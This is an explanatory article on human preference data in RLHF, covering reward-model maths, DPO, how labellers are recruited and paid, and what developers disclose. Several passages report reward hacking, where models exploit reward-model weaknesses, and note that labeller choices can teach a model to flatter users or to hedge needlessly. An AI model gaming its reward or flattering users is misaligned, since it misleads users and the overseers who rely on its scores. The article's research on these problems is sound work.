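# Human preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback: who ranks the responses, and how the choice of labellers affects the model

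## What is preference data, and how does a model learn from it?

Preference data records which response to a prompt a person, or sometimes another AI model, judged to be better. Developers of language models use it in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied RLHF to its GPT-3 model in 2022 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The basic unit of the data is a comparison, which consists of one prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. Anyone whose judgement is recorded is a labeller, including a contractor paid by the hour, a doctor, a volunteer, or a user who clicked on the answer they preferred.

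Preference data is needed because the first and longest stage of a language model's training teaches it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, both good and bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers. Preference data is one way to mark which of the model's possible responses people want.

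### Why developers ask for comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number for how good the attempt was, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. In a video game, the score can serve as that number, but nobody has a formula for scoring a letter of condolence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version of that function often produces a robot that scores well but doesn't do what the engineer intended. People can, however, recognise a good result, even one they could not have produced themselves.

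Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to choose. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning.

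Comparing responses also saves labellers effort when the responses are text, because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. However, a comparison only shows which response is better, and both may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, far too many for a person to judge each one. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict people's choices, and used its predictions to judge the attempts. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and game-playing agents did. The choice of labellers matters so much because, during reinforcement learning, the model is judged only by the reward model, which learned to predict human judgement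 from a limited sample of one group's choices.

### The steps of RLHF

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended it to nearly every kind of written instruction. The 2022 paper introduced the InstructGPT recipe, which most later recipes modify or depart from.

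Labellers first wrote good responses to about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to imitate those responses, which produced a starting model. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked several model-written responses. Most of these responses came from models that had received only this first round of training.

OpenAI trained the reward model on the orderings. It took a starting model and removed the final layer, which normally turns the network's internal state into words. It then had the network output a single number for each prompt and response. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

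The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human label attached, and writes a response. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the process. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

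### Turning choices into scores

A comparison is a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. As A's score rises further above B's, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

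Inverting the formula converts P, the share of labellers who prefer response A, into a gap between scores: r_A − r_B = ln(P/(1 − P)). If 73% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The gap rises to 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

The formula determines only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 0.99 and 0 fit the vote as well as scores of 100.99 and 100, so Ouyang and colleagues set the level by hand, shifting all scores until the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. The gap also doesn't show why the vote split. A hundred people could split 73 to 27 because 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B, or because all of them found A slightly better but wavered. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.99 in either case.

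In practice engineers fit the reward model to all the comparisons at once, by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. For a single comparison it is

```
loss = -ln( 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected))) )
```

or, in words, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller actually made. A reward model that scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one incurs a loss of 0.13. If it has them 2 points apart the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13. With the 73–27 split, the average loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, reaches its minimum of 0.58 when the gap is 0.99, and is back up to 0.86 when the gap is 3. An overconfident reward model thus does worse than one that treats the two responses as equal.

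When every labeller agrees, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Bradley-Terry also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as one option becomes much better than the other, whereas real people keep making them at some steady rate. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability can never exceed 95%. The same 73% vote then implies a gap of 1.13 instead of 0.99, so the scores depend partly on a guess about how careless the labellers are.

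### Turning rankings into comparisons

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, because ranking produces comparisons faster than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so 4 responses yield 6 and 9 yield 36. Over 33,000 prompts, that comes to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

The 36 comparisons from one ranking contain somewhat less information than 36 independent ones would. Once a labeller has put A above B and B above C, the third comparison follows, and a labeller who misread the prompt may get many of the 36 wrong together. Ouyang and colleagues found that because these comparisons were so closely related, shuffling them into the general pool caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern.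 Each response appeared in up to eight separate comparisons, so training adjusted the model to that response up to eight times.

To fix this, the researchers kept all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch, so that they produced one joint adjustment. They also averaged the loss over the pairs, which stops a prompt with 36 comparisons from outweighing a prompt with 6. The reward model became much better at predicting comparisons it had not trained on. Training also took less computation, because the model processed each of nine responses once instead of making 36 passes, one for each comparison.

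### Training against the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones in its comparisons. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, and that can include strange responses that no labellers ever saw and that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the language model learns to maximise

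```
score - β × ln(p_new / p_start)
```

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start has a penalty of 2.3β. Averaged over the model's responses, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the responses varied, since a model trained without it can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

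If training still goes too far, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) called this over-optimisation, and engineers also call it reward hacking. According to the summary of earlier experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), real quality usually improves at first as the model moves away from its starting point, then declines.

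Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective above, whose best possible solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rearranging this gives the score of any response as β × ln(p_new/p_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. A developer can therefore replace the scores in the ordinary reward-model loss with β × ln(p_new/p_start) and minimise that loss directly, with no reinforcement learning. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is largest for pairs that the model currently has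 in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at summaries and short dialogues. It still depends on the labellers, since any error or slant in their choices affects the language model directly, and over-optimisation occurs with DPO as well.

### Other sources of reward

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers have found several ways to use fewer of them. One is AI feedback, in which a language model reads the two responses, often with written guidance on what to look for, and supplies the preference label in place of a person.

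Another method is to grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often by an expert. The grader is now usually a language model, and its marks are combined into a single reward. A rubric makes the reasons for a high score explicit, but the reward depends heavily on the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes.

Another kind of reward, called a verifiable reward, comes from an automatic check. For example, a program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests. Lambert's example from writing is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, a fixed rule struggles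 with proofs and with answers that have many equivalent forms.

These methods can be combined. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same maths problem can serve as a comparison without a labeller. Human choices can also be used to train a model to write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this for research reports, and rewards the model when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

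### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer at the centre of the process. Reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), and in the newest recipes it usually takes most of the effort. Human comparisons are still used for what no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and the quality of open-ended writing. Rubrics are also used there, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically.

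NVIDIA's published recipes for its Nemotron models show the division most clearly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage covering 21 kinds of task with checkable rewards, a stage for software engineering, and then a separate RLHF stage. For the reward model, NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 (a public set of human comparisons), votes from Arena (a public site where visitors compare chatbots), and newly collected human preference data.

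Unlike InstructGPT's, that reward model is a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it gives scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several findings that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable language models tend to exploit weaknesses in the reward model more, so NVIDIA's engineers used a larger reward model and more training data. NVIDIA's October release, which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) documents, again relied mainly on RLHF for chat, with another round of new preference data.

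DeepSeek's engineers, by contrast, write in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they dropped the conventional reward model altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, they use rubrics to guide the training and the language model itself as the judge, and they say "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" is enough. Amazon's open recipe falls between the two approaches. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) commissioned no new human labels for *Rufus-Air* but still included an RLHF stage, which they put last because they saw a real risk of reward hacking there. That stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The creative writing result was still below the 60.3% that another developer's model reached from the same base.

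So a developer can benefit a good deal from preference training without hiring labellers, at least when someone else has already released suitable data or models. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. On a June 2026 Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the host guessed that some human preference data is still in use and that synthetic data has a much bigger role. The guest, a researcher who had just worked on open models, noted that DPO had disappeared from most leading recipes. But the guest suspected that the move away from preference training was partly a matter of fashion, because Nemotron 3 Super had gained so much from its RLHF stage.

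Three properties of human comparisons determine what a reward model can learn from them: accuracy, coverage and origin. Accuracy is how often the recorded choice is the one a careful judge would have made. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but a shared bias, such as a liking for longer answers, does not, and the reward model learns it as if it were quality. Coverage is how fully the comparisons span the prompts and kinds of response that the reward model will have to score. Origin is who the labellers were. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the stated preferences of a particular group, chiefly the hired labellers and OpenAI's own researchers, and they did not claim that it followed human values in any broader sense.

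## How do developers collect rankings from paid labellers?

A developer can recruit its own labellers, often through a freelancing site, or buy comparisons from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages labellers and sells their work. Either way, someone has to find people, teach them the task, design their interface and check their work. OpenAI's researchers documented these steps in detail for their 2020 summarisation project, in which labellers judged which of two short summaries better represented a Reddit post.

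### From recruitment to finished comparison

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes how an OpenAI team tried to avoid a problem from an earlier attempt to train a model on human feedback, in which labellers rated the model's output highly while the researchers thought it fairly poor. This time, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers and talked through disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They had no rule for trading these qualities off against each other, and the researchers expected labellers to learn how to do so from practice and feedback.

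OpenAI recruited labellers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and through two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs of summaries, they immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison.

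Before comparing two summaries, the labeller read them without the original post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss by unconsciously filling in the missing information. Then, with the post in view, the labeller compared the summaries and recorded a preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

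OpenAI's researchers sent most pairs to a single labeller to get as many comparisons as possible. But 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers see how often labellers agreed. The researchers showed labellers the cases where they had differed from their colleagues, and occasionally did the task themselves as a further check. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some discussed points of disagreement with the researchers on video calls. OpenAI kept the good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

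A labelling team's standards can also drift as new people join and experienced labellers get used to the task. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons in most batches between a summary from the starting model and one written by a person. A change in how often labellers favoured one source would have shown that the standard had moved. The standard stayed roughly constant over a project that produced about 65,000 comparisons.

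All this effort went into getting labellers to reproduce the researchers' own judgement. The team had defined its goal as summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because the researchers couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. Agreement between a labeller and a researcher therefore shows that the training worked, but it is little evidence of whether Reddit's readers would agree with either of them.

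### Screening labellers or trusting them

InstructGPT's prompts covered almost anything a customer might ask, including controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who would notice harmful content and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so they set candidates four tests:

- Candidates flagged sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the researchers' own flags.
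- They ranked several responses to customer prompts, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average grade of 6 on the third. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so in the last test it asked them what they knew instead. The researchers used their judgement to make the final selection from anonymised results. They kept the team to about 40 because it is easier to stay in close contact with a small group of full-time workers.

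Anthropic's researchers screened labellers far less for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They invited US workers with the "Master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers produced around 80% of the early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations with the model and kept the people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, without checking which responses they had preferred. These people and others hired through Upwork formed a group of about 30 "select" workers who regularly received the high-priority tasks.

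Anthropic's researchers adopted this policy partly because they guessed that people who write well also judge well, and they could assess writing at a glance. They also hoped that a large, varied data set would be as good value for money as a smaller one checked more intensively. Researchers normally check quality by carefully labelling a small set of examples and scoring every worker against it. That method suited this project badly because each worker held their own conversations, and late in the project the model they talked to changed about once a week. When workers reviewed each other's choices, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, since it is harder to choose between two responses on a difficult topic. Filtering by agreement would therefore have removed some of the workers Anthropic most wanted.

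In practice, the two policies differed less than their descriptions suggest. Anthropic also issued written instructions with worked examples, and its researchers discussed hard cases with the select workers daily on Slack. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and to be suspicious of any web link. Even so, workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers less often than OpenAI's labellers had agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

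The instructions labellers receive can matter as much as how they are selected. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, then reversed that priority for the final evaluation. It also told them to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this helped teach the model to hedge. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers did not test their suspicion by giving similar labellers different instructions and comparing the resulting models.

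OpenAI made one check on its selection of labellers by hiring a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did. But GPT-3 was easy to beat, so the result is little evidence that the groups would agree when responses were closer in quality, or on the sensitive prompts for which OpenAI had designed the screening.

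Both companies surveyed their labellers, as the summarisation team had before them. The surveys were voluntary and mostly small, and they used different age bands.

| | OpenAI summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic, general workers (2022) | Anthropic, select workers (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Largest nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | Not reported (recruited in the US) | Not reported |
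| White | 43% | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Age | 67% under 40 | 74% under 35 | 25% under 35 | 46% under 35 |
| University degree | 85% | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The difference in labellers' origin comes partly from a quick judgement about data quality. Bai and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, but restricted recruitment after spot-checks suggested that their data was considerably worse. They didn't study this systematically, though the restriction helped determine which country's preferences the model would learn.

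### Pairs, rankings, ties and reasons

InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses at a time. For Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, Meta's team instead had labellers compare two responses at a time. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about their labelling, quotes the team's main reason, which was to make the prompts as diverse as possible. Ranking nine responses to one prompt produces 36 comparisons, while reading ten responses in pairs produces five comparisons, each about a different prompt. For about the same amount of reading, pairs therefore cover more prompts but give less detail about each one.

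Labellers can also rate each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, and the developer can then pair the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information. InstructGPT's labellers rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before they ranked the whole set. OpenAI dropped an earlier question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

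A labeller can record a tie at the middle of a scale with an odd number of points, but must choose between the responses if the number is even. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labellers to mark ties when two responses were about equally good, then left the ties out of the reward model's training. Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no middle, and discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Both teams lost some information, because a tie suggests that the two responses deserve nearly the same score. Forcing a choice keeps the pair in the data, but the recorded winner may depend on something trivial.

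Most teams that ask how strongly a labeller prefers a response make little use of the answer. Anthropic's researchers treated every comparison they kept as equal. The summarisation team used confidence only to choose the examples on which they tested reward models, and set a separate threshold for each labeller, since people use the same scale differently. Meta went further. Its labellers called the chosen response significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or said they were unsure), and the engineers built those grades into the loss as a margin, m:

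```
loss = -ln( 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected - m))) )
```

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 with no margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the labeller saw a big difference. This helps only if labellers mean roughly the same thing by "significantly better".

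A comparison does not record the labeller's reasons. The summarisation team's website had space for explanations, and Anthropic later let its Upwork labellers rewrite a response, storing the rewritten version as better than the original. For Llama 3, Meta's labellers could edit the response they had chosen or tell the model how to improve it, which produced a three-way ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Some training methods can also use written criticism directly. Lambert notes that these methods offer a richer signal but require a more complicated collection process.

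Developers also have to decide whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. At Anthropic and Meta, labellers wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. InstructGPT's labellers mostly had to guess what a customer had meant, without seeing where the customer would use the response. But someone who has put an opinion into the prompt may prefer the response that agrees with it, and a model trained on those choices can learn to flatter. Lambert credits John Schulman, an InstructGPT researcher, with inspiring the question of whether to separate the two roles, and treats it as open. Separation makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to write each new message live, in reply to the response just chosen.

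Some of Anthropic's labellers did red-teaming, or trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two responses so that they could take the attack as far as possible. Their conversations therefore moved steadily towards worse responses, while those in the helpfulness data moved towards better ones. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise having labellers choose the better response throughout.

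### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Many developers buy comparisons from vendors instead of managing labellers directly. In Lambert's account of a typical purchase, finding a vendor can be difficult because good labellers are in short supply and vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Vendors often discount the first batches to win customers. The default contract may forbid the buyer from releasing what it makes with the data. Lambert also describes repeated cases of vendors delivering what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

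The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, often a long document listing priorities and difficult cases. Buyers have to book work in high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. If the model won't be ready in time, the buyer can't always postpone, because the vendor has already assigned its people.

A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, checking the data for instructions that were poorly written or that labellers misread, and asking for changes. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, they hope to see the data improving the model.

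The schedule is tight because buyers want on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses written by the model in training or a closely related one. The developer has to keep a suitable model running for the labellers, train on each delivery, and ideally supply an improved model before the next. A team that isn't ready to do this can't tell the vendor what to fix, and may spend the final weeks paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model, and calls this a cost of doing business. This is one reason smaller teams often make do with AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

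The batches are discarded because labellers need time and feedback to learn what a developer wants, a problem OpenAI also had in 2020. OpenAI gave its labellers both over a long project, using a chat room for feedback, whereas a vendor's customer has six weeks and has to send feedback through an intermediary.

### The paid workforce in 2025 and 2026

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Others named Appen, DataAnnotation, Prolific and Mercor. Some rated chatbot responses, while others judged search results, moderated content or wrote examples, so the results describe data work in general, not just preference labelling.

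The median wage was $15 an hour. Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60, and full-time employees and independent contractors about $21. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 over a full year. About two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

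Professionals can earn much more. In August 2026, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* reported that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $15 an hour, all 30,000 would have to work almost nine hours a day to average that much, so the typical rate is very probably well above what the 2025 respondents earned. The total covers all of Mercor's contractors, so it doesn't show what ranking responses pays.

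Part of the reason is that developers now buy different kinds of work. Mercor and its competitors hire white-collar professionals to teach models how to do their jobs, and Lambert writes that, alongside preference data, human data work now focuses mainly on writing prompts or on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Rubrics suit this work because they can be reused. A comparison covers only two responses and becomes less useful once the model changes. If a lawyer writes a rubric listing what a good contract review must contain, a grading model can apply it to thousands of responses, including ones from later models. A developer can therefore justify paying the lawyer a much higher hourly rate than someone who chooses between two responses.

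Several of the working conditions that workers described in 2025 could affect their labels. Some companies assign each task an average estimated time, and more than half of the respondents who worked under such estimates felt that they were often too short to do the task accurately. Hurried labellers might judge responses by what they can see at a glance, such as length or formatting, and if many did so, their labels would share a bias. About 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Workers who rated AI tools said they were frustrated that they couldn't give the nuanced feedback that might improve the tools.

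Turnover may also matter. The respondents' median time with their current employer was one year, and what labellers learn about one developer's standards on a short contract may be of little use on the next project. Subcontracting also separates labellers from developers. GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google's projects, employs some of them through at least seven other firms, so there may be several companies between a rater with a question about a difficult case and anyone who could answer it.

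AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that these conditions could lower the quality of AI systems, but they surveyed workers and did not test labels. Their sample may also over-represent dissatisfied workers, since they recruited through social media and worker networks after piloting the survey with union members. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, all 19 respondents found their instructions clear and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. They answered anonymously, but OpenAI was their client and they had unusually close contact with the researchers.

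The closest evidence on how pay affects labels comes from Anthropic, which paid its Mechanical Turk workers per task and its Upwork workers by the hour. The two groups of select workers were about equal in size, but those on Mechanical Turk produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people paid by the hour, but this was only an impression, and the two sites attract different people. A proper test would give similar labellers the same comparisons under different time limits or pay schemes, and check their choices against careful judgements. None of these teams reported such a test, so their work doesn't show how large the effect is.

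### What developers disclose

Chalkidis checked the published documents of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions. These included how the developer recruited and trained its labellers, how it chose the prompts, how much data it collected and whether it released any. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades, and only for early work published in 2022 and 2023. After that, disclosure fell sharply or stopped.

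OpenAI said that it had collected more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say who made them, and it gave no further detail about labellers in its documents up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it uses several data work platforms, whose workers choose between model outputs and test the models for weaknesses. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include preference data. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not the number of labellers or their backgrounds. It described reading and writing tests for labellers, although these may have applied only to those who wrote example responses. Alibaba's engineers said that annotators ranked responses for Qwen 2 but did not say who the annotators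 were.

Commercial secrecy is one likely reason developers publish little about how they collect rankings. Chalkidis gives more weight to other reasons: developers' attention has moved to reasoning and agents, the labelling process may have changed too little to seem worth describing, and AI feedback has replaced much of the human work. We can't tell from the documents which explanation is right or, for the newest models in the survey, whether developers used human comparisons at all.

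Developers publish even less of the data itself. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 project. OpenAI released comparisons from two projects that preceded InstructGPT, one on summaries and one on long answers to questions. Chalkidis found no other releases by the five companies behind these models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The surveys in the table above total 183 responses, all from 2022 or earlier, and Chalkidis found no demographic information about the labellers behind any of the later models.

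## What changes when volunteers or a developer's own staff do the ranking?

Volunteers usually rank responses out of interest, or in return for free use of a chatbot. Employees do it as part of a job that may not otherwise involve labelling. Both differ from contractors in the prompts they write, the care they take and their stake in the result. The largest volunteer projects have published their data and a good deal about their contributors. Developers have published little about labelling by their own staff, and much of what is known about it comes from news reports.

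### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an open-source project to build a free equivalent of the data behind ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks on its website. They wrote prompts, answered other people's prompts as the assistant, rated messages for quality and ranked the answers. The data set has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and people wrote all but 8,576 of them. The volunteers were therefore mostly ranking each other's writing, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked a model's output.

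The organisers divided the work into single steps so that someone who left after five minutes had still contributed something. Each conversation was a tree, with a prompt at the root and alternative replies branching from it. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of 66,497 trees, about 52,000 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery, and 10,968 were complete. Writing the assistant's replies earned more points on the project's leaderboard because it took more effort and often some research. Even so, many volunteers said they enjoyed this task most.

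Under the ranking guidelines, volunteers were to put accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length and their own beliefs. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one. The project's published settings specified three rankings of each set of replies, which the organisers merged with a voting method called ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, this method counts how many people ranked each one above the other. It then accepts the results in order, starting with the most decisive, and skips any that contradict those it has already accepted.

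Suppose seven people rank replies A, B and C. Three rank them ABC, two BCA and two CAB, so five prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. The method accepts the two 5–2 results and drops the 4–3 result, so the merged order is A, B, C.

The merged order doesn't show how close the vote was, so a reward model trained on it treats a 5–2 win exactly like a 7–0 win. A developer can keep that information by training on the individual votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 5–2 vote by itself implies a gap of only 0.92 between the two scores.

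Volunteers also did much of the moderation. Contributors lost points when others marked their replies as spam, and moderators could consult a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints. The organisers banned people who pasted in ChatGPT answers. They also searched for telltale phrases, but acknowledged that some of these answers probably remained. An automated toxicity detector gave deleted messages higher average scores than retained ones, for example 1.39% against 0.18% for sexually explicit content.

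Although anyone could contribute to the project, 89% of the 270 people who answered a survey on its Discord server were male, and the median age was 26. By contrast, 44% of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's much smaller survey were women. The Discord survey probably missed people who tried the site once and left, but they contributed less. Most messages were in English or Spanish, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A small number of heavy users produced a significant proportion of the data, so the data set probably over-represents their values and interests.

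Kilcher and colleagues trained several models on the data. The clearest evidence about the rankings comes from two versions of a model with 30 billion parameters, one trained only to imitate good replies and the other trained with RLHF:

| Test | Imitation only | With RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language tasks (average) | 68.03 | 68.51 | Not reported |
| Chat quality, judged by AI (Elo rating) | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
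| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

RLHF helped with chat and apparently hurt coding, whereas OpenAI had reported more uniform gains for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because their reward model learned from rankings of human-written replies but had to score replies written by a model. If so, the problem was which replies were ranked, and paid contractors ranking the same ones would have had it too. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether volunteers rank worse than paid labellers.

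### Arena

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a public website that university researchers launched in 2023 to rank language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

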